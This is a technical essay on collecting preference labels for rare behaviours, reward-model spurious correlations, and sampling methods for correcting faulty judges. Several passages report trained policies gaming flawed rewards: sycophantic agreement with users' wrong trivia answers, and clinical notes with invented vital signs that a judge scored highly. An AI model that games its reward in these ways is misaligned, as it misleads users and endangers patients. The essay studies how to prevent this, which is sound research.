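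The number of comparisons in a dataset is a poor measure of how much behaviour people saw. In *PAWS* (2026), a study of preference learning for robots, ten people each made 50 comparisons per task from 100 video segments. If all ten used the same segments, each segment appeared in ten of the 500 comparisons on average. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) turned each annotated pair of answers into about ten training pairs. They caution against simply counting pairs because some kinds may be less useful for training.

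### Generating, screening and judging

The total cost has three parts. Generating a trajectory costs *g*, checking whether it shows the behaviour costs *s*, and judging one comparison costs *c*. If someone wants *k* examples and *J* comparisons, the average total is

$$\frac{k}{p}\,(g + s) + J\,c$$

Only the first term depends on *p*. A rarer behaviour requires generating and screening more trajectories, but judging the examples found takes the same effort as judging examples of a common behaviour.

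In *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (2025), people choosing robot behaviours through a series of queries took an average of 27 seconds per query. At that speed, 100 judgements take 45 minutes, however rare the behaviour is. Screening ten-second runs by eye to find 100 examples takes 56 minutes if the behaviour occurs in 30% of runs and 28 hours if it occurs in 1%. Screening therefore takes up just over half of the human time at the 30% rate and 97% at the 1% rate.

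Generating the runs can also take a long time. Jelley and colleagues note that modern games often have to run in real time to produce their images, so 10,000 ten-second runs need about 28 hours of play. Several machines can share that work, though, and it does not tire human labellers.

Comparing every pair of options takes many judgements. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026) tested ways for people with paralysis to tell an assistive robot what they prefer. Comparing every pair of 18 robot configurations would have taken 153 judgements, and the researchers stopped participants after 30 minutes to prevent extreme fatigue. This effort comes from the number of comparisons requested and would be the same if every configuration were common.

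In the standard pipeline, labellers receive random pairs and judge them all, with no separate screening step. A pair with no example of the rare behaviour therefore takes as much labelling effort as a pair with one.

### What human labels cost now

Lambert puts the price of one human preference in 2026 at about $1 or more, and sometimes above $10 per prompt, compared with less than one cent for a judgement by a leading AI model. Suppose labellers judge random pairs at $1 each, and the policy shows the behaviour in a fraction *p* of its responses. A pair in which exactly one response shows the behaviour then costs $1 / (2*p*(1 − *p*)) on average. That is $2.40 when *p* is 30%, $5.60 at 10% and about $50 at 1%. At $10 per pair, the 1% case costs about $500.

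Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Human or Synthetic?* that a human-labelled example costs $1.30 to $1.55. They divided the crowdworker costs of a 2022 project, at least $60,000, by its 39,000 to 45,000 samples. The estimate covers only labour and uses old prices, so it is weak evidence of what a buyer would pay today. They also generated and labelled pairs with openly available models, for one to two cents each.

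Cheaper judgements lower the price of each comparison but don't make the desired behaviour more common. In the same study, $1,000 bought nearly 100,000 machine-made pairs for training a helpful assistant, but the trained models stopped improving well before that point. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that further pairs added less and less because they all came from one generator and one judge. Human labels are still useful. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which combined human and machine labelling to train reward models, reports that fully automatic curation did not give satisfactory results.

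Labelling speed depends heavily on what people have to look at. *Direct Post-Training Preference Alignment for Multi-Agent Motion Generation Models Using Implicit Feedback* (2025) timed five people as they judged which of two traffic simulations was more realistic. Judging a pair took an average of 0.7 seconds with one vehicle or other road user in the scene, 9.8 seconds with 20 and 42.1 seconds with 80. The researchers estimated that one person would need about 633 days to label all the comparisons in their experiments. They ran the timing study in a hurry and describe it as a rough guide.

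Annotators take even longer to compare long texts. CH-Wang and colleagues' annotators took an average of 419 seconds, about seven minutes, to choose between two long answers to a difficult question about a document. At that speed, collecting 100 contrasting comparisons from random pairs would take 28 hours if the behaviour appeared in 30% of answers and 65 hours if it appeared in 10%. At 1%, it would take about 590 hours, or nearly 15 forty-hour weeks.

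In a user study with simulated robots, *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) found that people gave more preference labels in the same time when the interface had them compare behaviours in groups rather than in pairs.

Buyers also pay for labels they never train on. The contractor used by Ziegler and colleagues tested its workers on questions with known answers and discarded the work of those who did badly. In a short project, these questions could easily outnumber the labels used for training.

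Lambert says a smaller contract today costs about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over six weeks and more waste in the early batches. At $1 to $10 per comparison, that would buy between 50,000 and 500,000 comparisons. If the behaviour were as rare as the game agent's missing combination, only about 300 to 3,000 of those comparisons would contain the contrast. A team that noticed the shortage after the fourth delivery would have two deliveries left to change what it collected.

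### When a low rate does not matter

Finding a rare behaviour takes little human time if a program can recognise it. *PosteriorBench* (2026), a test of methods for sampling rare outputs, uses 50 million responses from a small language model to each of 20 prompts, with no response longer than 50 tokens. It defines seven behaviours by simple text patterns, so a program can find every example. A behaviour with a rate of one in 100,000 appears about 500 times in 50 million responses. A person who spent one second on each response would need almost 14,000 hours to find those 500.

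A program can detect the game agent's missing combination just as easily, by recording the spawn point and jumppad in each run. The 6,700 runs needed for 20 examples would still take 18.5 hours of play, but sixteen machines could finish them in just over an hour. A person would need to watch only the 20 examples and any runs they wanted to compare them with.

Lambert gives mathematics and precise formatting instructions as areas where programs can also create the preferences, by pairing an answer that passes a check with one that fails. People then don't need to judge the answers.

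Short samples make rare behaviours faster to find, even without a program to search for them. Ziegler and colleagues' story continuations were only 24 tokens long, about a sentence. If a reader can judge each continuation in two seconds, finding 100 examples of a behaviour that appears in 1% of them takes about 5.6 hours. If each sample took three minutes to read, the same search would take 500 hours.

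An imperfect automatic check can also save most of the labelling time. Suppose 1% of the game agent's runs show some behaviour, and a program flags 95% of those runs but also wrongly flags 5% of the others. About one in six flagged runs then shows the behaviour, so a person would watch roughly 620 flagged runs to find 100 examples, which takes 1.7 hours instead of 28. The check is less useful if its mistakes follow a pattern. If the 5% of examples it misses include every example from one spawn point, the labeller will never see those examples, however many runs the policy plays.

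## What does scarcity do to the reward model?

When a behaviour is rare, the few labelled examples may also share an incidental feature, such as a starting point. A reward model trained on them can learn to score that feature instead of the behaviour. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives a parallel from CoinRun, a simple video game in which the coin is always on the right. Agents can learn to run to the right rather than to get the coin.

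Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found in a systematic study, *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, that irrelevant features, noisy preferences and a partial view of the situation could each make reward misidentification worse. Policies trained on the resulting rewards moved away from the behaviour that people had compared, and got high scores from the reward model but low true rewards.

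### How accurate were the game study's reward models?

Jelley and colleagues built two kinds of reward model for *Bleeding Edge*. Both turned each frame of a run into a list of numbers, and a small network learned to produce a score from these numbers. One kind took the numbers from inside the fine-tuned policy, while the other used a random projection, which mixes the raw pixels using fixed random weights.

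The reward models built on the policy ranked about 90% of test pairs correctly after 100 comparisons, and nearly 100% after 500,000. This held for both jumppads, even though 84% of the successful runs to the right jumppad came from the bottom-left spawn point. The imbalance in the examples made little difference to ranking accuracy.

The random-projection models gave much more variable results. With more comparisons, they generally improved for the left jumppad but got worse for the right one, where accuracy fell to about 20%. The researchers suggest that these models may have learned to prefer short runs from the bottom-left spawn point, but they did not test this, for example by comparing the scores of runs to the same jumppad from different spawn points.

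The suggestion would explain why only the right-hand models got worse, but it doesn't fit an accuracy of 20%. The training and test runs came from the same policy, so the bottom-left spawn point was a useful clue in both. If a fifth of all runs reached the right jumppad, a model that always preferred bottom-left starts, and broke ties by preferring shorter runs, would rank roughly 90% of the test pairs correctly. A model that had learned nothing would get about 50%. At 20%, the model was ranking four pairs in five backwards, so at least part of the failure must have another cause.

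### When does the incidental feature win?

Even so, a reward model could easily make the mistake the researchers describe, especially if it cannot clearly detect the real behaviour. If a fifth of runs reached the right jumppad, 84% of those runs started in the bottom left, compared with 10% of the rest, and 1% started on the right, compared with 62%.

Now suppose the reward model can tell from the images whether a run reached the right jumppad, but is wrong 10% of the time. Seeing an apparent arrival then multiplies the odds of a real one by nine, and seeing an apparent miss divides them by nine. The model combines this with what it has learned about spawn points:

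| What the model sees | Spawn point | Images | Combined effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom-left start, apparent miss | × 8.2 | ÷ 9 | × 0.91 |
| Right-hand start, apparent arrival | × 0.016 | × 9 | × 0.14 |

The model gives the higher score to the run that appears to have missed. That order would reverse only if the model identified the destination correctly about 96% of the time. A model that identifies the destination perfectly doesn't need the spawn point. This may be why the policy's own representations worked much better than random projections.

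Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, analyse the problem mathematically for direct preference optimisation (DPO). In their simplified linear model, with one real feature *c* and one incidental feature *s*, the weight that training gives to *s* is proportional to

$$\mu_s - \frac{\Sigma_{sc}}{\Sigma_{cc}}\,\mu_c$$

Here μ is the average difference between winner and loser in a feature, Σ*sc* is the average product of their differences in the two features, and Σ*cc* is the average squared difference in *c*. The second term is the difference in *s* that the difference in *c* accounts for. The incidental feature therefore gets weight only if it helps predict the labels beyond what the real feature explains. That can happen because labellers favour it, or because the model measures the real feature badly.

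None of these averages depends on the number of comparisons. More comparisons from the same source make the estimates more precise but don't remove the weight on the incidental feature.

Moya and colleagues tested this on a language model that chose between invented hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better, while features such as lobby size and building age only correlated with quality in the training data. The model chose the better hotel 92% of the time when that correlation held, 74% when it disappeared and 64% when it reversed. A smaller neural network was about 25% accurate when the correlation reversed, which shows that a reversal can push accuracy far below chance. The game study's test set didn't contain such a reversal.

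### Why ordinary test accuracy hides the fault

Suppose a subgroup makes up a share *s* of trajectories, and a reward model ranks every pair involving it wrongly. In random pairs, the lost accuracy is

$$1 - (1-s)^2 = 2s - s^2$$

The loss is only 0.6 percentage points for a subgroup that makes up 0.3% of trajectories, and only two points for one that makes up 1%.

The game study's 1,400 test runs form 979,300 pairs, but at a rate of 0.2% to 0.3%, only about three or four of those runs went from a right-hand spawn point to the right jumppad. Four runs would appear in fewer than 5,600 pairs, so a reward model could rank all four last and still score 99.4%. The nearly perfect accuracy of the best models is therefore very weak evidence that they rank the missing behaviour correctly.

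The simplest way to improve the test is to measure accuracy separately for each subgroup. This requires enough distinct runs from each subgroup, not just enough pairs. In the game, a program could find more runs, or the researchers could look for them in the original recordings of human players.

Human recordings would also provide a test set from another source, in which the accidental pattern may not hold. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) describes a case where such a pattern failed. Each problem in one experiment contained four foods from one category and one from another, and the right answer was the odd one out. A reward model trained only on problems with four fruits, for example, could learn to choose whatever was not a fruit. That rule works on problems with four fruits, but models trained on one category often did no better than random guessing on others.

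Testing a reward model on other models' answers is no substitute for testing it on answers from the policy being trained. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested one reward model that was 76% accurate on other models' answers but only 59% on the policy's own. Another was 63% accurate on other models' answers and 66% on the policy's own. Testing only on other models' answers would have favoured the first reward model, even though it was less accurate on this policy's answers.

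The most direct test changes the incidental feature and keeps everything else the same. *DynaCF* (2026) rewrites the preferred answer to remove surface features such as formatting, length or tone, while keeping its content. It then counts how often the reward model switches to scoring the rejected answer higher. For the game agent, the equivalent would be to compare two runs to the right jumppad that are equally quick but start from different spawn points.

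Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, used a benchmark that varies style and correctness separately. It contains correct and incorrect answers, each written in three styles from short and plain to long and formatted. Their reward model had an average accuracy of 66.9%, made up of three very different results:

| Which answer has the longer or more formatted style | Accuracy |
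|---|---|
| The correct one | 87.6% |
| Neither | 70.6% |
| The incorrect one | 42.4% |

When style and correctness pointed in opposite directions, style usually won.

### A wrong score, or nothing to score

Scarcity can harm training in two ways. The reward model may score the desired behaviour wrongly because it learned from too few examples. Or the policy may never show the behaviour during reinforcement learning, so even a perfect reward model can't reinforce it. More labels can fix only the first problem, and only if they include the right contrasts.

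The game agent's failure to learn the right jumppad was probably mostly due to the second problem. In later experiments, the agent learned the right jumppad with preference fine-tuning but not without it, using the same reward model, trained on 500,000 comparisons, in both cases. Half of the episodes began on the right, so the reward model must have scored successful runs from there well enough for the agent to learn from them. The reward models' high test accuracy is weaker evidence, because it would look the same even if they scored right-hand starts badly.

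The base policy learned the two sides more evenly with the same reward models, which suggests the same thing. In both cases, changing the policy that produced the runs made a large difference even though the scoring stayed the same.

This evidence is strongest for the reward model with the most comparisons. A set of 100 comparisons covered only about 15 runs, and there is about a 96% chance that none of them showed the missing combination. A model trained on that set may well have given the combination poor scores too. Across the study, more accurate reward models generally led to better results.

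Razin and colleagues explain mathematically why a perfectly accurate reward model can still train a policy poorly. Accuracy depends only on whether the reward model ranks answers correctly, but learning also depends on reward variance, which measures how far apart the scores are for the answers the policy actually produces. If nearly all of those answers get the same score, reinforcement learning has almost no signal for improving the policy.

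If a behaviour that appears with probability *p* earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0, the reward variance is *p*(1 − *p*). This is 0.25 when the behaviour appears half the time, but about 0.005, or 50 times smaller, when it appears once in 200 attempts, as it does for the game agent from the right-hand spawn points. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the average variance. A 50-fold fall in variance makes this minimum time about 3.7 times longer, and the actual delay can be much greater.

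They also tested this with a 2.8-billion-parameter language model, using an existing reward model to stand in for human preferences. They shrank the gaps between that reward model's scores without changing their order, which produced a perfectly accurate but weak version. The policy improved much more slowly with this version than with less accurate reward models that left wider gaps between the scores of its answers.

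Across the reward models in this experiment, variance correlated at 0.83 with the true improvement after one pass through the training prompts, compared with −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's own answers. The average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations come from only a handful of reward models, one of which was built to demonstrate the effect. Accuracy matters more in longer training, because a policy can eventually exploit a reward model's errors and get worse by the true measure.

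### Balancing the comparisons

One way to correct training comparisons that favour an incidental feature is to change how much each comparison counts. Wang and colleagues estimated how giving more weight to each training pair would affect their reward model's errors in each of the three style conditions. They then calculated weights that should reduce the model's reliance on style, and retrained it on the same pairs using those weights.

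Accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% when the incorrect answer had the richer style, but fell from 87.6% to 73.6% when the correct one did. Overall accuracy barely changed. The reward model relied much less on style, but it didn't become better at recognising correct answers. A more detailed set of weights raised overall accuracy by 1.7 points but lowered accuracy on a separate benchmark by 4.3 points.

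Other methods give more influence to groups on which the reward model performs badly. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) trains a reward model to handle shifts in the mix of its data. This improved accuracy on one set of reasoning problems by 23.4%, and on three others by 2.4% to 5.5%. Preparing for larger shifts improved performance only up to a point, after which it dropped.

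When groups of people have different preferences, a reward model trained on everyone's comparisons tends to learn what the majority prefers. *PAFO* (2026) therefore trains the model further on each minority group's comparisons to produce a separate model for that group. This requires knowing which group each comparison belongs to and having enough comparisons from each minority group to learn from.

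Giving rare examples more weight does not add information about the behaviour. If three of 1,000 runs go from a right-hand spawn point to the right jumppad, counting each one a hundred times gives them the influence of 300 runs. But the reward model still has only three examples of the behaviour, and may learn to reward other features they happen to share.

Moya and colleagues add new comparisons instead, which they call ties. A tie pairs two answers that are equally good but differ in incidental features, and a coin toss decides which one to label as the winner. Since the incidental feature is no help in predicting these labels, training reduces its weight. If a quarter of the training pairs are ties, and the incidental differences in them have five times the variance of those in ordinary pairs, their linear theory puts the remaining weight at no more than

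$$\frac{0.75}{0.75 + 0.25 \times 5} = 37.5\%$$

of what it was. In the hotel experiment, ties raised accuracy from 74% to 83% when the incidental pattern disappeared, and from 64% to 87% when it reversed. Accuracy on ordinary test pairs stayed at 92%.

Ties could be especially useful for rare behaviours because the tied runs don't have to include the rare behaviour. In the game, two equally quick runs to the left jumppad from different spawn points would make a tie, and the policy produces plenty of those. A reward model trained on these ties might learn to ignore the spawn point for runs to the right jumppad too. A linear model would, but a neural network could learn to ignore it only for runs to the left. Someone also has to suspect that the spawn point is influencing the reward model before making the ties.

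Training on a tie changes nothing if the model already gives both answers the same score. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) therefore choose the ties with the largest score gaps, which they can measure without further training. These ties reduced reliance on incidental features about as much as a larger number of randomly chosen ones. The researchers also keep some ties out of training and use their score gaps to measure how much reliance remains.

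*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports smaller gains from a similar idea. The models it tested preferred structured answers 89.5% of the time. Further training on counterfactual examples designed to counter such biases reduced the average difference between the models' preferences and people's by 10.6%.

### Does more varied data help?

Collecting answers from more sources can also make an incidental feature less useful. If one language model writes all the preferred answers and another writes all the rejected ones, a policy can learn to recognise the writer instead of the better answer. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) replaced such pairs with a pool of nine models, which improved the average score of three of the four policies trained on the data. The results were still well below those from comparisons in which a judge model had assessed the answers themselves.

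The range of answer quality may matter more than the number of models supplying the answers. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) collected answers from 30 language models, then tested smaller groups of those models. Using the five largest and five smallest worked about as well as using all 30, while using only the 15 largest was substantially worse. The experiment measured the policies trained on the comparisons, not the accuracy of a reward model. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) found that including fewer low-scoring answers made reward models less accurate. Removing bad answers can therefore remove contrasts that a reward model needs.

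Variety doesn't help if it comes mainly from making the answers worse. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) tested two ways of getting more varied answers from a language model, asking it for different answers and raising its sampling temperature. Both lowered answer quality, and policies trained on the resulting answers often did worse.

A small set of relevant comparisons can sometimes match a much broader one. Krishna and Sahoo (2024), in *Solving the Inverse Alignment Problem for Efficient RLHF*, worked with a small GPT-2 model and about 75,000 existing comparisons. In each of two rounds, they trained the reward model on only 2,000 comparisons, chosen for answers similar in style to the policy's own, and they tested four ways of choosing them. A judge model preferred the final policy's answers to those of a policy trained with all 75,000 comparisons 55% of the time for two of these methods, but only 41%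 of the time for the other two.

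## Which policy should supply the examples?

Krishna and Sahoo selected from existing comparisons. A team that still has to collect its labels must also choose which policy will generate the trajectories. The base policy produces more varied trajectories, while the fine-tuned policy produces more successful ones. The team could also train a policy on a provisional reward and label what that policy does, or combine trajectories from several policies.

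At the success rates in the game study, a labeller would have to watch about 1.6 times as many runs of the base policy as of the fine-tuned one to see the same number of successes. But the base policy would be the better source of the missing combination, a right-hand start and the right jumppad, if more than about three in 1,000 of its runs showed it.

### Training the base policy on another policy's labels

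Jelley and colleagues came close to testing this choice. They applied reinforcement learning to the base policy, using the reward models they had trained on the fine-tuned policy's runs. The split between the two sides was more even, with the left still slightly ahead. But the base policy learned more slowly than the fine-tuned policy and ended with a lower success rate.

This experiment changed the policy being trained but kept the same labelled examples, so it cannot show whether examples from the base policy would have been better. It does show that a reward model can be useful for training a more varied policy than the one that supplied its examples. Starting from the base policy was still less effective for the right-hand jumppad than preference fine-tuning, which brought the agent there almost every time.

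### The case for labelling the current policy

Labels can be informative about the task in general but be of little use to the policy being trained. Hu, Li and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* with an agent that had to cross a square to reach a goal. They used an existing method that stores all the agent's past experience and selects parts of it for labelling, either at random or where several reward models disagree most. Both ways of selecting mostly picked movements that the current policy no longer made. When they selected only from recent movements, the agent learned much faster from the same number of labels.

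They then tested the idea on six simulated walking, running and standing tasks and three robot-arm tasks. Their full method drew its comparisons from the ten most recent trajectories, gave recent experience more weight in training, and cut each labelled pair into many shorter ones. It clearly outperformed earlier methods on the walking, running and standing tasks. A program that knew the true reward supplied the preferences, so the labels contained no human error.

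On-policy sampling suits these tasks because the agent can improve in small steps from what it already does. It cannot improve this way on a behaviour that is missing from its recent runs.

On-policy sampling also helps when training proceeds in rounds, because each round can make the next one's labels more useful. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) explains this through coverage, which is how much probability the sampling policy gives to trajectories that the final policy may produce. The paper measures coverage by comparing how much the two policies' outputs vary.

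Suppose the only feature that matters is whether a run takes the right exit. A policy that takes it with probability *p* has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*) on that feature. If the final policy should take the right exit half the time and the sampling policy takes it 0.3% of the time, the variances are 0.25 and 0.003, a ratio of about 84. If the first batch of labels raises the sampling policy's rate to 5%, the ratio falls to about 5, and 16 times as many random pairs in the second batch as in the first contain one run that takes the right exit and one that does not.

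Kim and colleagues analyse this for DPO in a simplified linear model. Let *C* be the worst-case coverage ratio at the start, *R* a limit on how far the policy's parameters begin from the target, and ε the error allowed at the end. Ignoring constants and smaller factors, the numbers of comparisons needed are

$$n_{\text{fixed}} \approx \frac{C}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad n_{\text{on-policy}} \approx \max\!\left(\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\; C \log\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

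When *C* is 1,000, *R* is 4 and ε is 0.1, a method that samples only from the starting policy needs about 100,000 comparisons, while the on-policy method needs about 3,700.

However, each on-policy batch must contain at least about *C* comparisons, including the first, which comes from the starting policy. Kim and colleagues cite earlier proofs that, in the worst case, no method that starts from the base policy can avoid this requirement, because the policy may be unlikely to produce the best action even once. On-policy sampling therefore speeds up learning after the first examples of a rare behaviour appear, but it doesn't make those first examples easier to find.

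In an experiment on summarising posts, on-policy DPO kept improving over five rounds, while DPO on a fixed dataset stopped improving early and then got worse. The on-policy version had an advantage in this comparison because it received new labels in every round, while the other version reused the labels from the first. On general chat, three on-policy rounds raised an eight-billion-parameter model's length-adjusted win rate against a reference model from 32% to 45%, while three passes through a fixed dataset raised it to 41%. Reward models supplied the labels in both experiments.

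Repeated rounds can also narrow the policy that supplies the examples. In some methods, the KL penalty in each round penalises the policy for moving away from the previous round's policy instead of the original one. Kim and colleagues point out that this compounds the effect of the reward. Five rounds with a penalty strength of 0.1 have the same optimum as one round with a strength of 0.02, so a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds between two behaviours by 148, compared with 2.7 after one round at 0.1. One such method reached a win rate of 43.8% in its third round and fell to 42.9% by its fifth. Keeping the original policy as the reference avoids the compounding.

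### When the current policy hides the problem

On-policy sampling works badly when a reward is wrong about something the current policy rarely does. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) studies policies trained on a cheap judge, such as a language model that scores answers. Experts label a small sample of outputs, developers use the labels to correct the judge, and the policy then trains on the corrected judge. On-policy sampling here means drawing the sample from the base policy, just before this training begins.

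Developers usually wait until a trained policy shows unwanted behaviour before correcting it. Jelley and colleagues recommend collecting preferences on that behaviour, retraining the reward model and repeating as necessary, and they note that the developers of Llama 2 went through five versions of their reward model. Each repetition needs new labels and another training run, so Dandapanthula and colleagues ask which outputs to label to prevent the unwanted behaviour.

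Let *h* be the true reward, *r* the corrected judge and *q* the distribution that supplies the labelled outputs. The regret is how much worse the policy trained on *r* does than one trained directly on *h*, counting both the true reward and the KL penalty. With β again as the penalty strength, their result is

$$\text{regret} \;\le\; \frac{1}{2\beta} \times C_q \times \mathrm{Var}_q(h - r)$$

The variance measures the judge's remaining error on the kind of outputs that people labelled, and is unaffected by any constant difference between *h* and *r*. The coverage factor *C_q* is the largest ratio of an output's probability under a trained policy to its probability under *q*, across the policies trained on *r*, on *h* and on every blend of the two.

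If training raises an output's probability from 0.3% to 30%, an error on that output counts 100 times as much after training as it does in the labelled sample. The proof applies the same reasoning to every policy between the one trained on *r* and the one trained on *h*. The regret is a weighted sum of the error's variances under those policies, and each variance is at most *C_q* times the variance in the labelled sample.

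### Sampling from the envelope

Nobody can calculate *C_q* in advance, because it depends on the true reward. Dandapanthula and colleagues therefore assume that both the true reward and the corrected judge lie within a certain distance of the original judge. For each output, they find the highest probability that training on any reward within that distance could give it. They then sample outputs from what they call the envelope distribution, which is proportional to these probabilities.

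Suppose there are only three possible outputs, and their highest probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5. These add up to 2.0, so the envelope samples the outputs 45%, 30% and 25% of the time, and no output can become more than twice as common after training as it was in the sample. If all three were sampled equally often, the first could become 2.7 times as common. An older theorem from coding theory shows that no other distribution has a smaller worst-case ratio than the envelope.

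The envelope starts from the policy trained on the original judge and gives extra weight to outputs that are improbable under that policy. Developers can sample from the envelope by drawing outputs from the policy and keeping each with a probability that depends on its weight. The researchers acknowledge that developers usually cannot check the assumption about distance.

They calculate the possible saving in a simple case with one good output and *K* bad ones. The base policy produces a bad output with total probability ε, spread equally, and the judge mistakenly scores all the bad outputs above the good one. Each label corrects the judge only for the output it describes. Every bad output needs a label, which makes this another case of the coupon-collector problem:

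$$n_{\text{on-policy}} \sim \frac{K}{\varepsilon}\log K, \qquad n_{\text{envelope}} \sim K \log K$$

With *K* = 100 bad outputs and a total probability of 1%, that is roughly 46,000 labels compared with 460. Any other way of sampling needs at least on the order of *K* log *K* labels.

Missing even one bad output can be serious. Suppose the judge scores it 0.1 above the good output and β is 0.01, so training multiplies its odds relative to the good output by about 22,000. It started with a probability of 1% divided by 100, or one in 10,000. After training, it makes up about 69% of the policy's outputs.

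### Trivia answers and clinical notes

The first experiment comes close to this simple case. A language model answered 58 trivia questions, each after a user had suggested a wrong answer. It had to choose between the correct answer and the user's. Because it also received a relevant fact, it chose wrongly 3.1% of the time. The judge rewarded agreement with the user. Optimising against the judge with a penalty strength of 0.25 raised the error rate to 37.7%.

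Dandapanthula and colleagues then replaced the judge's score with the true one for every answer they had labelled. After 256 draws, the error rate was 2.1% with the envelope but still 33.5% with the base policy, because almost every draw from the base policy was a correct answer. Labelling all 116 possible answers took 450 draws from the envelope and more than 14,000 from the base policy. They calculated the optimised policies exactly, without training any network.

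Each question had only two known answers, so labelling both would have taken 116 labels in total. The experiment is therefore better evidence that sampling from the base policy requires many labels than that the envelope has any special advantage.

The second experiment used a more realistic task. A four-billion-parameter model wrote clinical notes from transcripts of doctor's appointments, and a larger model judged how complete the notes were. The judge gave credit for recorded vital signs without checking whether anyone had mentioned them. In one appointment the doctor said only that the vital signs looked normal, but the note listed a blood pressure of 120/80, a heart rate of 72 and other values, and the judge gave it full marks.

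For each way of sampling, the researchers labelled eight notes, and another language model used the labels to rewrite the judge's instructions. They then trained the note-writing model with DPO and repeated the procedure three times. Before training, 1.6% of notes contained three or more invented vital signs. After 128 updates, the share was 19.8% when the labelled notes came from the base policy and 1.0% when they came from the envelope. A quality score fell from 0.651 to 0.563 with the base policy's notes and rose to 0.658 with the envelope's.

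A language model supplied the true labels and quality scores instead of physicians. The size of the effect is also uncertain, with a 95% interval of 5 to 41 percentage points for the difference in invented vital signs. But an earlier version with different models gave a similar result, with 17.4% of notes affected when the labels came from the base policy and 0.2% when they came from the envelope.

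The researchers also tried labelling outputs from the policy trained on the original judge, without the envelope's extra weighting. The clinical results in this table come from a shorter run of 64 updates.

| Source of labelled outputs | Trivia errors after 256 draws | Draws to label all 116 answers | Notes with three or more invented vital signs, out of 192 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 33.5% | Over 14,000 | 29 |
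| Policy trained on the judge | 4.8% | 1,055 | 1 |
| Envelope | 2.1% | 450 | 4 |

For the clinical notes, the simpler method did at least as well as the envelope. Training on the faulty judge had already made the invented vital signs common enough to find.

The envelope's weighting mattered more in a simulation where the judge overrated four bad outputs by different amounts. The policy trained on the judge mostly produced the most overrated output, so labelling its samples corrected only that rating and left the regret above 3.4. Labelling 64 samples from the envelope brought the regret below 0.2.

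### Does this help with rare good behaviour?

All these results concern rare bad outputs that a judge scores too highly. Finding a rare desired behaviour is a different problem, because the existing reward may score it too low or not measure it at all.

The regret bound still applies because it does not depend on the direction of the error. A policy trained on the true reward would often take the right exit, so a labelled sample that almost never includes that exit has a very large coverage factor. The coupon-collector calculation also applies if every rare good output needs its own label. If a reward model can learn a behaviour type from a few examples, the calculation is too pessimistic, and finding *k* examples takes *k*/*p* trajectories on average.

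However, training on a faulty judge makes overrated outputs more common and underrated ones rarer. Suppose 1% of a policy's runs take the right exit, β is 0.02 and a provisional reward scores the right exit 0.1 above everything else. The odds of taking the right exit rise by a factor of 148, and at the optimum 60% of runs take it. If the reward instead scores the right exit 0.1 below everything else, only about one run in 15,000 takes it.

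A policy trained on a provisional reward can be the best source of examples or the worst, depending on whether the reward favours the wanted behaviour over the common alternatives. The reward doesn't have to be accurate otherwise. In the game study, preference fine-tuning produced a useful policy, which went to the chosen jumppad more often, but Jelley and colleagues did not collect new labels from it. Sampling a few dozen runs before and after such training would show whether the behaviour had become more common, unless it was extremely rare to begin with.

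Training on provisional preferences is riskier when they come from the policy's own tendencies. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy*, Lang, Huang and Li (2024) retrained a reward model on an optimised policy's outputs without new human labels. They sampled ten answers to each instruction and grouped them by meaning. When one group was large enough, they treated an answer from it as better than an answer outside it. This raised the win rate against a reference model from 46.8% to 50.2%. However, if only one of the ten answers showed a desired behaviour, the method could use that answer only as the losing example.

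The envelope can in principle help with underrated behaviour, because it gives extra weight to any output to which the policy trained on the judge assigns low probability. But most such outputs don't interest the labeller. In the simulation with four bad outputs, 16 labels removed over 90% of the regret when there was one harmless output, but it took 64 labels when there were 13. Games and language models allow far more rare, useless behaviours than this simulation does.

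The practical version used for the clinical notes also discards too few outputs to make a rare behaviour much more common. Its target was to keep 80% of the outputs drawn. At that rate, a behaviour that makes up 1% of the outputs drawn can make up at most 1% / 0.8 = 1.25% of those kept. Raising a behaviour from 0.3% to 30% this way would require discarding at least 99 of every 100 outputs. In some of the simulations, getting one usable sample would have taken hundreds of thousands of draws or more.

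Dandapanthula and colleagues also tried training a policy to sample from the envelope directly, by adding a bonus to the judge's score for improbable outputs. This worked on small problems where they could list every output, but they have not yet shown that it works with a language model.

### Mixing two policies

A half-and-half mixture of the two policies gives every trajectory at least half the probability that either policy gives it. Finding a behaviour therefore takes, on average, at most twice as many runs as it would with the better policy alone, even if nobody knows beforehand which policy is better.

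Kim and colleagues use this guarantee in a theoretical method that takes half its samples from the current policy and half from a distribution designed to spread samples so that no answer's features are measured too poorly. They prove that two rounds are then enough to reach a given accuracy, and that the number of labels needed doesn't depend on the starting policy's coverage. Their experiments did not test the mixture, and using it would require a known list of features and a way to produce particular answers on demand.

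Mixing policies yields few examples of a behaviour that all of them rarely produce. In the simulation with four outputs overrated by different amounts, mixing the base policy with the policy trained on the judge did little better than using the trained policy alone, because both rarely produced three of the four. Hu and colleagues found that performance fell when they took 20% or 50% of their comparisons from all past experience instead of recent trajectories. Their older material was mostly behaviour the agent had outgrown, so this is a reason to avoid adding variety at random, but not to avoid a source with many examples of the wanted behaviour.

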